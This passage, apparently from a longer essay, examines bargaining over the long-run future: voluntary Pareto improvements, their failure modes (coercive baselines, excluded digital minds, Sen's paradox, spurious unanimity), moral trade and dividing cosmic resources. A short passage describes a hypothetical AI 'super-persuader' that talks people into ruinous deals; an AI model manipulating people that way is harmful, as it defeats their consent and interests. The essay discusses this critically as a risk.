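The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, puts more trust in many voluntary bargains than in one great settlement. Its approach comes from *Gaming the Future*, a book by Allison Duettmann, its chief executive, with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson. One chapter shows the present world as a dot on a chart, with worlds that Alice prefers higher up and worlds that Bob prefers further to the right. Both have reason to move up and to the right, and neither needs to persuade the other of an ideal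 first. Carol and Dave, who have never heard of Alice and Bob, can meanwhile strike a separate bargain. The book calls civilisation's tendency to drift towards mutually preferred worlds paretotropism, by analogy with plants that grow towards the light.

For this to work, people need to be confident that others won't force them into anything. If Bob expects Alice to pursue her plans without his consent, he may attack first, and Alice, expecting that, may attack before he does. Foresight calls this a Hobbesian trap, and wants respect for consent to become a Schelling point, a solution so obvious that people settle on it without discussing it. For example, two armies might both stop at a river. Another example is the US Constitution, which neither political party would have written as it stands. Both accept it because they are more afraid of what a convention to rewrite it might produce.

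Foresight now funds research on applying these ideas to AI. Its request for proposals, *Coordination and accountability*, suggests that agents with very different minds could cooperate by agreeing on which boundaries to respect, without combining their preferences into a common goal. Each would have "a protected fallback" if talks failed. Its *Secure AI Grant* supports work on safe cooperation among several AI agents. Much of this resembles the security that Drexler's argument needs, but on a smaller scale that researchers can build and test before resources grow a thousandfold.

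Small voluntary steps may not lead far enough, however. *Exploring cooperation the path to utopia*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the problem to turning the card game hearts into poker one rule at a time, which would probably produce several bad games on the way. Large improvements also nearly always hurt somebody. A simpler American tax code would help the public but hurt Intuit, which sells tax-filing software, so a strict rule of universal consent would let Intuit block it. Drexler allows for this by promising gains only to "almost" everyone, though how many people could lose under that promise depends partly on what the new world is compared with. But the post also argues that countries can sometimes make very large changes by following their own incentives, provided they agree on what to forbid. In one of its examples, many countries obtained nuclear reactors and accepted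 monitoring to stop them from making weapons. This has worked far better than people expected in the 1950s, though not perfectly.

The speed of adoption is another difficulty. A reader who admired the version of the chapter that Duettmann (2025) published as *2. Skim the Manual* thought voluntary contracts might be the best hope of escaping a race to disaster, but called their speed "a key weak point". Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able to impose worldwide measures quickly, perhaps including intensive surveillance or a single global authority, if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe. But Foresight's programme is meant to prevent anyone from having that kind of power.

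AI might also weaken consent. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Alice could use one to get Bob to agree to a deal that ruined him, and it would still pass for voluntary cooperation. They suggest that consent might count only if Bob had a qualified AI adviser or if an AI guardian approved the deal for him, though he would then have to trust one AI system to protect him from another.

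## When a Pareto improvement misleads

A super-persuader could ruin Bob by making him misjudge the deal he was accepting. But people can also understand a deal, be right that everyone gains from it, and still lack a good justification for it. Whether the deal is justified depends largely on what they compare it with, whom they count, which of their preferences they include and why they agree.

### Better than war, worse than today

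A robber who offers to take a wallet instead of shooting its owner is proposing a Pareto improvement on the shooting, because the owner keeps his life and the robber gets the money. This doesn't justify the exchange, since the robber created the alternative that makes it look attractive.

Economists often defend a principle of free contract, roughly that governments should not interfere with voluntary agreements between adults that harm nobody else. The economist Kaushik Basu points out in *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) that this principle requires an account of what is voluntary, and therefore of what is coercive, and that economists have said very little about either. The Pareto test can't supply that account, because it compares two outcomes regardless of how the worse one came to be the alternative.

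States can be in the same position. Suppose two states each value today's world at 0.6 and an all-out race to build transformative AI at 0.3. The stronger state proposes a treaty worth 0.7 to itself and 0.4 to its rival. Both prefer the treaty to the race, but the rival would be a third worse off than today. If the stronger state then builds so many data centres that the race would be worth only 0.1 to its rival, it can cut its offer to 0.2 and still claim that both sides gain.

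One remedy is to compare every deal with today's world as well as with what happens if the talks fail. The treaty fails this test, but today's world may no longer be an option. If the race will start unless both states sign, the weaker state can choose only between 0.4 with the treaty and 0.3 without it. It should probably sign, but that doesn't make the terms fair. Comparing deals with today's world also protects people who benefit from an existing injustice. Abolishing slavery made slaveholders poorer, so it wasn't a Pareto improvement on the world before abolition.

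A better baseline might be what would have happened if neither side had tried to make the other worse off. That rules out the robber's offer and the threat behind the second treaty. But it requires the parties to agree on what they are entitled to do. If a company speeds up its AI research and then offers to slow down in return for concessions, the human preservationist may see blackmail, while the successionist may think the company is giving up something it had every right to do.

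### People and minds who are not at the table

A deal is a Pareto improvement only if no party loses, so counting fewer parties makes the test easier to pass. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, partly to avoid fighting one another over it. Each European government could reasonably think it had gained, but no African ruler took part.

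An agreement about the long-run future could repeat this on a larger scale. Two powers might end an arms race by dividing up the nearby stars and using digital minds to settle them. Those minds would have no part in the negotiations, and neither would future people or animals. If the digital minds can suffer and nobody protects them, the agreement could benefit both powers and still create an s-risk.

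The signatories may care about those who are absent. A suffering-focused stakeholder would refuse to sign, because the treaty would be worse by their own standards. But then the digital minds are safe only if someone at the negotiations cares about them and is willing to use bargaining power to protect them. Governments could instead appoint representatives for those who are absent. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but can't veto anything.

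A representative has to decide what the absent party wants. This is fairly easy for a pig in a crowded shed, which would at least want less pain, but much harder for a digital mind that doesn't exist yet. The successionist thinks such minds would want to be created, while the suffering-focused stakeholder wants above all to protect them from a life of misery, so the two would choose different representatives.

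Counting future people also raises what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Large policies affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If a treaty leaves the people of the twenty-third century poor but with lives worth living, it hasn't made any of them worse off, because those particular people would never have existed without it. The treaty can therefore pass the Pareto test even with future people included, although it leaves the future much worse than it could have been. A minimum standard avoids this problem, because a rule such as "create no mind whose life will be mostly suffering" doesn't compare anyone's life with the life they would otherwise have had.

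### Objecting to how strangers live

Even if everyone affected could take part, some of them would have preferences about how the others should live. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen proved that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with even a very small amount of personal freedom. His best-known example involves a single copy of a pornographic book and two men called Prude and Lewd. In Crooked Timber's account, *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Prude wants nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than leave it to Lewd, because he thinks it would do Lewd more harm. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more.

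| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The contradiction takes three steps:

1. Prude should be free to decide whether he reads the book or nobody does. He prefers nobody, so "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it".
2. Lewd should be free to decide whether he reads the book or nobody does. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it".
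3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle the former beats the latter.

Whichever outcome society chooses, another is better by the standard of either individual freedom or the two men's shared preference. If society respects both men's freedom, Lewd reads the book, though both would have preferred Prude to read it. If it follows their shared preference, Prude reads the book even though he hates pornography, and Lewd, who likes it, doesn't get to.

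Sen proved that when there are at least three options, no rule can always follow unanimous preferences, give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each, and avoid ranking options in a cycle. Sen called this kind of final say an extremely weak form of liberty. It might only let a person choose whether to sleep on their back or their belly, whatever their "nosey" neighbours prefer.

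Distant communities could face the same problem. Suppose the members of one community upload their minds to computers, while those of another live under a strict religious law that they all accept. Each community assigns a value of 1 to living its own way and −3 to the existence of the other's way of life. Each gets 1 − 3 = −2 if both carry on, and 0 if both give up their way of life. A treaty that abolishes both ways of life is therefore a Pareto improvement, although it makes everyone live in the way that strangers many light years away would like.

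Each community would still prefer to keep its own customs whatever the other did, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, credit an earlier writer, Fine, with noticing that Prude and Lewd face the same dilemma. They add that people who meet repeatedly can escape it by cooperating for as long as the other side does. Here, though, cooperating would mean that each community polices the other.

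Saari and Petron also propose limiting the rights themselves. People would lose the final say over a choice between two options if someone else strongly objected, meaning that the objector ranks at least one other option between the two. They prove that this removes the contradiction, and compare it to noise laws that the police enforce only when a neighbour complains. But Prude and Lewd each rank the other's free choice last and the alternative first, with an option in between, so both would lose their freedom. The rule makes sense for loud music, which keeps the neighbours awake, but is much less attractive for a way of life that the objectors will never see or hear.

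A more liberal reply is to ignore preferences about other people's lives when deciding whether everyone gains. But these include some of the best moral preferences people have, such as wanting a distant dictator to stop torturing prisoners. This case differs from the earlier one because the prisoners object too. If the test counts everyone who lives in a community, the prisoners' own interests are a reason to stop the torture, and the test doesn't need to count outsiders' distaste. This would protect the uploaders and the religious community, as long as their members really can leave.

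It wouldn't settle every dispute, because outsiders may disagree about whether a victim exists. One community might see uploading as a kind of emigration, and the other as mass suicide followed by the manufacture of copies. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict in Sen's paradox can still arise when people are allowed to describe the same events differently, which some had hoped would soften it. Sen thought that liberty might depend less on finding the right rule than on people coming to respect each other's choices. If each community's dislike of the other's customs counted for 0.5 instead of 3, each would get 0.5 by carrying on with its own, and neither would want the treaty.

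### Agreeing because of incompatible forecasts

People can also agree on a deal because they disagree about what it will do. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country deciding whether to let an international organisation build it a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people think the bridge will bring in foreign goods and ideas that will end a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge only to make it a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat this as a reason to build it. He calls such agreement spurious unanimity, because people share a preference while their reasons conflict. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning.

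Two parties who want different futures could easily do the same. Suppose they can either accept a compromise worth 0.6 to each or set up a process that will eventually adopt one side's ideal in full. The process is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Each party is 80% sure it will win, so each values the process at 0.8 and prefers it to the compromise. The table shows what the process is worth if both parties use the same forecast.

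| Chance that A's ideal wins | Worth to A | Worth to B | Who prefers the process to the compromise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (A's forecast) | 0.8 | 0.2 | Only A |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | Neither |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 20% (B's forecast) | 0.2 | 0.8 | Only B |

A gains only if its chance of winning is above 60%, and B gains only if A's chance is below 40%. Both can't be true, so the parties both prefer the process only because at least one of them is wrong about A's chance.

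Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a stricter test that excludes deals of this kind. A deal passes if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and if they would also all prefer it under some single belief, which nobody needs to actually hold.

They illustrate the test with two deals. In the first, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the chance at two in three and Bill at one in three, so both expect to profit. The bet fails the test because they couldn't both expect to profit if they shared a forecast. In the second, Agnes wants to start a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it doesn't. She gives it a 90% chance of success but can't bear the risk of losing her own money, so Barry puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit.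 He gives the company only a 30% chance, but still expects to make 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. Agnes and Barry disagree as sharply as Ann and Bill, but both would still want the deal if they shared either forecast. It passes because it moves a risk to someone more willing to bear it.

The process for choosing an ideal fails the test, as the oil bet does. Gilboa and colleagues prove that the test can also be applied without using probabilities. A deal passes only if, for every weighted average of the parties' interests, at least one possible result makes that average higher than it would be without the deal. With equal weights, the process gives an average of 0.5 whoever wins, which is lower than the compromise's 0.6. If the compromise were worth only 0.4 to each party, the process would pass, because an even chance of winning would then be better for both.

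An outsider can apply the test without knowing what the parties believe, which is useful when rivals have reasons to hide their forecasts. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator asking a pension fund and an investment bank for a single belief that would justify a large trade for both. But the test covers only the agents in the model, so it doesn't account for digital minds left out of it.

In a later paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that their definition might also exclude too much when people don't assign a definite probability to every outcome. Hardly anyone can assign such probabilities for the next thousand years. Competent adults might reasonably resent a regulator who forbade them to bet, but the risk of a bet matters more when a government makes it on behalf of people who never chose to take part.

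### How much agreement should a critic reject?

Mongin also thinks that unanimity can be spurious even when everyone knows what will happen. In another version of his example, the bridge will certainly destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the traditional way of life gone, but they dislike making the poor more comfortable because the poor may then demand more say in politics. Sentimentalists want the poor to be more comfortable but regret losing the traditional way of life. Both groups support the bridge because each thinks the result it wants outweighs the one it dislikes. Mongin still denies that an observer must endorse their choice.

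Mongin's argument is about what an impartial observer has to accept, and he doesn't tell the two groups to stop cooperating. If people took it as a reason not to make such agreements, they would have to give up most of the cooperation between rival ideals, such as that between Maritain's Christian and his rationalist, who support the same list of rights for different reasons. Gilboa and colleagues make a more useful distinction. They accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, and object only when it depends on incompatible beliefs.

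The line between tastes and beliefs is less clear for visions of the long-run future, which few people regard as a matter of taste. A happiness maximiser usually thinks that happiness really is what matters and that people who deny this are mistaken. They may then expect careful thinkers to end up agreeing with them, and that forecast can be wrong.

### Is support for later reflection a bet?

Many people would leave the choice of an ideal to later generations who have had more time to think, as in proposals for a long reflection. The happiness maximiser may support this because they expect wiser people to want to maximise happiness, and the preservationist because they expect wiser people to want to stay human. If these are their only reasons, they are like the two parties who were each 80% sure of winning.

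The two sides might have better options than the compromise. If they reflect first, they could discover an ideal that both would value at 1. Let q be the chance of this, and suppose that otherwise each side is equally likely to win, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0. Reflecting first is then worth q + (1 − q)/2 to each side, which is more than the compromise's value of 0.6 if q is above 20%. People who think their own values may be mistaken have a further reason to wait, since they want to find out whether they are.

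The no-betting test requires only that some shared belief would justify the deal, so it can't show people's real reasons for agreeing. Adding an outcome that is good for everyone to the list of possibilities can be enough to make a bet pass. Gilboa and colleagues give an example in which two investors are each certain of a result that would profit only themselves. Their joint project passes because of a third result, good for both, that neither thinks will happen.

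Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, suggest a stricter test, in which everyone must prefer the deal under each party's beliefs. The original process fails because it is worth only 0.2 to B by A's forecast. But suppose each side gives a 50% chance to a shared ideal, 35% to its own and 15% to its rival's. By either side's forecast, the process is worth 0.85 to the forecaster and 0.65 to the other. Both figures exceed 0.6, so the process passes, even though each side is still more optimistic about itself.

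The parties could also compare forecasts before they commit. Mongin uses a puzzle to show how this can change minds. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, look at it in secret and put it back. They then say whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (none or two) or odd (one). Someone who has drawn a white ball says odd, because the other person's ball is probably black. But if both say odd, each learns from the other's answer that both drew white balls, and they change their answers to even.

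Similarly, a party that is 80% sure of winning should become less confident on learning that an equally thoughtful rival is also 80% sure of winning. If both move to 50%, the process is worth 0.5 to each, and they should take the compromise instead. If they can't agree on a compromise, and the alternative is a race worth 0.3 to each, both should still choose the process, and that doesn't depend on either being wrong about its chances.

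## Moral trade and dividing the future

A deal between people who want different things can benefit both sides without anyone being mistaken, unlike a deal based on incompatible forecasts. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to help people in poor countries and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty.

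Victoria already gave about $100 a year to poverty charities, but she wouldn't give 1% of her income for their sake alone. She accepts because the deal roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Paul finds eating meat only slightly more convenient than not eating it, and under the deal, giving it up sends several hundred dollars a year to people he wants to help. Both think the deal makes the world better, though they still disagree about whether animals matter.

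Ord defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". This includes someone paying a stranger to give up meat, where only the payer gains morally. He calls a trade pure if both sides think the result is morally better, and people with rival visions of the future mostly need trades of this kind.

### Trades between opponents

Victoria and Paul care about different causes, but people on opposite sides of one cause can also trade. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity supporting it. If the donations would cancel out, both do better by sending the combined $2,000 to Oxfam, which they also admire.

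The trade can work even if each thinks their own charity is twice as effective as the other. Each then values the two donations together as much as $500 to their own charity, so they should still agree if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to that charity. They can't both be right about the charities, but the deal doesn't depend on their mistake. It passes the no-betting test because they would want it even more if they thought the charities equally effective.

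Such trades are rare. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let voters in different states swap votes. For example, a supporter of the Green candidate Ralph Nader in a swing state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. Repledge, a site set up before the 2012 election, was meant to match Democratic and Republican donations and send the money to charity, but it never completed a trade. Ord presumes that unresolved legal questions stopped it, but the political scientist Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, says that the regulator approved it and the founder lacked the roughly $2 million needed.

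Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, suggests other reasons why opponents seldom cancel their donations. Each side may overrate its own effectiveness, and some people donate to show which side they are on. The donations may also offset each other only in part. For example, a gift to an anti-abortion group does not offset the medical services that Planned Parenthood provides alongside its campaigning for abortion rights.

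Moral trade also requires what Ord calls counterfactual trust, which is trust that the other person wouldn't have done their part without the deal. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria's money buys her nothing. Even Paul may not know what he would have done. A contract can't solve this problem, though short deals between people who know each other well reduce it. States face the same problem, since a government can offer to give up a weapon it never intended to build.

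### Why compromise can beat an even fight

Tomasik applies the same idea to a struggle over the whole future. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats disappear. Whichever side builds the first artificial general intelligence can impose its ideal. Each side values its own victory at 100 and the other's at 0, and each has a 50% chance of winning, so the expected value of fighting is 50 for each side.

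The ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of termites. The welfarists could therefore propose removing the 60% of suffering animals that the ecologists would miss least, while keeping some of every species. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as victory. Each side would then get 60 for certain instead of an average of 50.

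To see where the extra 10 comes from, suppose that insects and other small animals account for 60% of the suffering but only 40% of what the ecologists value, and that large animals account for the rest. Removing the small animals gives the welfarists 60 and leaves the ecologists with 60. If small animals accounted for 60% of both, removing them would leave the ecologists with 40, and the two values would add up to 100, as they do in a fight. Both sides gain because they care about the animals in different proportions, so each can concede what matters less to it.

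On a chart with one side's value on each axis, fights at different odds lie on a straight line between the two outright victories, with an even fight at the midpoint (50, 50). The compromise at (60, 60) is beyond the line, so the Pareto frontier bulges outward. It also bulges when both sides satisfy their most important wants first. For example, if value rises with the square root of a side's share of resources, half the resources give each side about 71% of the value of having them all.

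Both sides can gain from a deal even if one is stronger. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, the fight would be worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists, so they would reject the 60–60 deal. But a deal that removed only 40% of the small animals would give the ecologists 84 and the welfarists 24. The weaker side gets much worse terms, which Tomasik accepts as unavoidable.

The compromise depends on what the ecologists want from nature. Tomasik suggests satisfying some of them with lifelike robot animals that feel no pain. But an ecologist who values nature because nobody manages it might consider that a complete defeat.

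### An agent that prefers the gamble

Some agents would rather fight even when they could split the resources peacefully. Tomasik imagines one that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. If M is all the matter available, a 50% chance of getting everything is worth M²/2 to this agent. Half the matter for certain is worth only (M/2)², or M²/4, so the agent prefers the gamble.

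Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, and even this one would accept a large enough share. It prefers a guaranteed share above about 71% to the gamble, because 0.71² is just over 0.5. A rival whose value rises with the square root of its share would settle for anything above 25%. If the first takes 72% and the second 28%, they get values of about 0.52 and 0.53, more than the 0.5 each would expect from an even fight.

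Two agents of the first kind couldn't agree on any split, but they could toss a coin for everything instead of fighting. Ord suggests a similar solution for two people who have different projects but would achieve more by working together. Suppose that working alone is worth 5 to each, a joint effort on their own project is worth 10, and a joint effort on the other's is worth 4. Neither will join the other's project, but tossing a coin to choose the project is worth 7 to each. They could also take turns, or the person whose project they choose could give money to the other's favourite charity.

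### The Milky Way for one side, the other galaxies for the rest

Space is so large that some ideals would need only a tiny part of it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society where most people want a future that is good by ordinary standards, while a minority of total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have every other galaxy within reach. By Tomasik's figures, the Milky Way contains about a thousandth of the stars in our supercluster of galaxies, so the utilitarians would give up very little.

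The majority in this example has a satiable view, one that a limited amount of resources can almost fully satisfy. The utilitarians' view is linear, like the happiness maximiser's, so the maximiser and the human preservationist could make the same trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend setting aside a small share of all resources for views that are easy to satisfy, since this could almost fully satisfy many of them.

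People with satiable views may have reason to make such a deal early. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that once people are very rich and have met their ordinary needs, their remaining preferences may be linear in resources. Someone who would have been content with a planet might then want a thousand galaxies, each full of copies of themselves.

Dividing space does little for the suffering-focused stakeholder, who cares about what happens in every galaxy. This stakeholder would do better with the exchange Tomasik recommends, accepting settlement in return for safeguards. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect bargains of this kind to help digital minds. If most people care little about such minds and could treat them well with little sacrifice, a minority that cares a great deal could offer the majority something in return for doing so. But a ruthless party could also threaten to mistreat those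 minds unless the minority met its demands. Such threats might make the future worse than if nobody could bargain.

### Goods that serve two views at once

Parties who all want more resources may still be able to use the same resources for two purposes. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of one group that values only bliss and another that values mainly wisdom. The two groups could build a single society whose members are both blissful and wise.

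Suppose that each of two groups controls one galaxy, and that using it in the way the group likes best is worth 1 to that group. If they instead use both galaxies to produce a mixed good that each group values at a fraction h of its ideal, each gets 2h. Both gain if h is above 0.5, and at best they double their value. A society 90% as good as the ideal by both standards would give each group 1.8. One 40% as good would give each 0.8, which is less than the 1 they would get by keeping their galaxies separate.

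Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people with different linear views will usually find a good mixture. If each group has a very particular idea of the best use of matter and energy, a mixture will probably serve both badly. How much each group achieves then depends mostly on the resources it controls before trading. They guess that if one person in a thousand has the right altruistic values, such people might make up about one in a hundred of those with linear preferences. Trade would do little to increase that share.

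People with similar views may gain less from trade than people with dissimilar ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both think worship matters most but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Claudia could put a temple in a protected forest and both get most of what they want. Annie and Bob want the same temple for different gods, and neither thinks anyone can worship both at once. Two happiness maximisers who disagreed about which experience was the happiest could have the same problem.

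This applies only when neither side sees much value in what the other wants. If Annie thought Bob's worship was 90% as good as her own, she would gain little from trade because she would already be mostly satisfied.

Pelc argues that political polarisation makes moral trade harder as well as more necessary. Someone who cares intensely about animals and not at all about software can trade easily with a meat-eating campaigner for open-source software. When people's opinions on every subject follow party lines, they have fewer neutral subjects to trade on.

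### Sharing with digital minds

The most demanding claims on future resources may come from minds that don't exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider super-beneficiaries, which can turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people can. Digital minds might qualify because computers could copy them quickly, run them thousands of times faster than a human brain, and support them without houses or farms. Engineers might also design them to feel more pleasure and less pain. A total utilitarian who took this seriously would want to give them all resources and let humanity die out once people were no longer useful.

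Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. They give the values for policy C, and the two low values follow from what each side wants.

| Policy | Share to humans | Share to super-beneficiaries | Value to a total utilitarian | Value from an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Very low | 100% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 100% | Very low |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% | Perhaps 90% or more |

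An even chance of A or B would be worth only about half of the ideal to each side, so both should much prefer C. Someone who doesn't know which moral view is right has the same reason to choose C. Shulman and Bostrom would add measures against creating extreme suffering, even if humans had to give something up, because humanity can thrive without such suffering and it is terrible according to many moral views.

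The 90% figure depends on enormous growth. If the world became a billion times richer, 0.01% would be 100,000 times as much as humanity has today. After the thousandfold growth in Drexler's example, 0.01% would be only a tenth of what humanity has now, so policy C would leave people much poorer.

The policy also specifies how resources are divided, but not who governs. A human preservationist who wants humans to make the important decisions might not consider it 90% as good as policy A, however rich humans became. If every digital mind had a vote, humans would be a tiny minority. Limits on copying could prevent that, but they might look like discrimination against digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom reply by imagining that humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. In that case, human societies would surely restrict reproduction, so similar limits on digital minds needn't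 be unfair.

### Moral public goods

When many people share a weak concern, they may gain far more from trade than two people can from a mixed good. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good.

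If they act separately, everyone chooses the simulations and gets a value of 1. If they all choose the shared good, each galaxy is worth only a thousandth as much to each person, but everyone benefits from all million galaxies and so gets a value of 1,000. In general, when N people each value their own project k times as much as the shared good, switching together multiplies the value each person gets by N/k, so they all gain whenever N is greater than k.

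A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit themselves. Forethought's examples include poverty relief, better treatment of animals and the reduction of existential risk. Preventing intense suffering could be another. Vinding expects most people to support it weakly, but they could fund a great deal of it if enough of them acted together.

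Forethought also works through an example with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person spends x dollars on basic needs and y dollars on simulations of themselves, and everyone together spends g dollars on the shared good. Each person values the result at √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g. The table shows how they would spend the money.

| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
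|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A person acting separately gains 0.025 from another dollar of simulations but almost nothing from another dollar of the shared good. They spend on basic needs until another dollar there is also worth only 0.025, which happens at $400. If everyone acts together, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, which is worth 0.05 to that person. That is more than they gain from another dollar of simulations, or from another dollar of basic needs after the first $100.

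It is hard to get everyone to contribute. In the million-galaxy example, an owner who secretly switches back to simulations gains 1 and loses a thousandth, so every owner is tempted to switch. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one the Magdeburg students faced when they didn't know the threshold. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would remove the temptation, but a single refusal would block it. If only 90% had to sign, many people would hope to be in the other 10%. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute.

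Forethought therefore prefers a government that spreads power widely and can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. This would suit the happiness maximiser better than a world of fully independent communities, but liberal pluralists may object to a tax that pays for other people's ideals.

The argument also depends on how people's demand changes with price. Some people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does, so they wouldn't give more if others matched their donations. People might prefer to cooperate in smaller groups. A nationalist who values a benefit to their nation 100 times as much as the global good would rather cooperate with a billion fellow citizens than with 10 billion people worldwide. People might also cooperate on a shared goal that an outsider would hate, such as excessive punishment for wrongdoers.

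### Would people accept moral trades?

In 2024, Pelc ran two survey experiments with about 4,300 respondents to test how Americans feel about moral trade. In the first, 2,244 people imagined having $100 for a cause they supported and meeting someone who had $100 for the opposite cause. The two could agree to give all the money instead to a charity the respondent had chosen, such as a children's hospital or an animal shelter. About 86% of those given a version about Democratic and Republican causes accepted the trade, compared with 73% of those given a version about abortion.

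Before answering, half of the respondents read about members of Congress trading votes on each other's bills, while the rest read about how a bill becomes law. Pelc expected the text about trading votes to make moral trade seem normal, but it made people less willing to accept a trade. The effect was clear among people who judge acts mainly by duties. It did not appear among those who judge acts by consequences, but the estimate for that group is imprecise, so the two groups may not differ.

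Pelc asked participants for the main reason they might hesitate. Of those offered the party-political trade, 27% said they didn't trust Taylor to keep the deal, as did 23% of those offered the abortion trade. Fewer (14% and 17%) said people shouldn't make deals based on political or moral beliefs. Only 4% said the party-political trade would betray their beliefs, but 12% said this of the abortion trade.

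The second experiment, with 2,139 Democrats and Republicans, took place in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign. This time the money would go to public parks, and Pelc varied whether the opponent was a moderate or a strong partisan. About 83% accepted the trade, including 78% of strong partisans and 88% of moderates.

The opponent's commitment made almost no difference to how attractive the trade was. Pelc had expected a committed opponent to make it more attractive, and suggests that dislike of such people cancelled out the effect. That explanation may be unnecessary, because stopping a $100 donation to the other party is worth the same whether a fanatic or a moderate would have given it.

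These acceptance rates are high for the middle of an election, but the money was imaginary. Respondents also only had to agree to send a donation elsewhere, not to accept a law or a way of life they hated. Strong partisans, who are the most likely to have real donations to trade, were less willing.

Pelc also tested whether an imaginary trade made people more tolerant of the other party. The estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant. In *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, a conference abstract on the experiments, Pelc is more hopeful and writes that trading may itself foster political tolerance.

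### Values that people refuse to sell

A sacred value is one that a person refuses to give up for money or other ordinary benefits. Tomasik reports that offering people money to give up such a value can make them less willing to compromise, and that researchers have found this even in the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Pelc thinks the text about trading votes may have caused a similar reaction. He cites experiments from 2000 by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in which people defended a sacred value more strongly after facing a compromise over it.

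Some people object to trades even when everyone involved consents. Hauge, Kverndokk and Lange (2024), in *On the Opposition to Market Institutions on Moral Grounds*, surveyed people about markets in human organs, sex, surrogate motherhood and carbon permits, among other things. Such markets meet substantial opposition, although nobody would have to take part.

The design of a trade can affect how people judge it. *The Morality of Market Exchanges* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2026) finds that support for contested markets depends partly on whether institutions can separate paying the supplier from deciding who receives the good. For example, a public agency might pay kidney donors while doctors give the kidneys to the patients who need them most.

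Tomasik also reports that people are more willing to concede on one sacred value in return for a concession on another. An offer of a thousand galaxies for the Earth might insult a preservationist who considers the planet sacred. The same person might accept the successionist's artificial heirs in those galaxies if the successionist promised never to touch the Earth, unless the preservationist also held it sacred that humanity should have no such heirs anywhere.

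## Choosing one bargain and keeping to it

Two parties can both want a trade and still fail to agree on its terms. The happiness maximiser might offer the preservationist the Earth, while the preservationist wants the whole solar system and a wide empty border around it. Either arrangement could be better for both than a fight. The fourth premise is that the parties can settle on one such arrangement and then stick to it.

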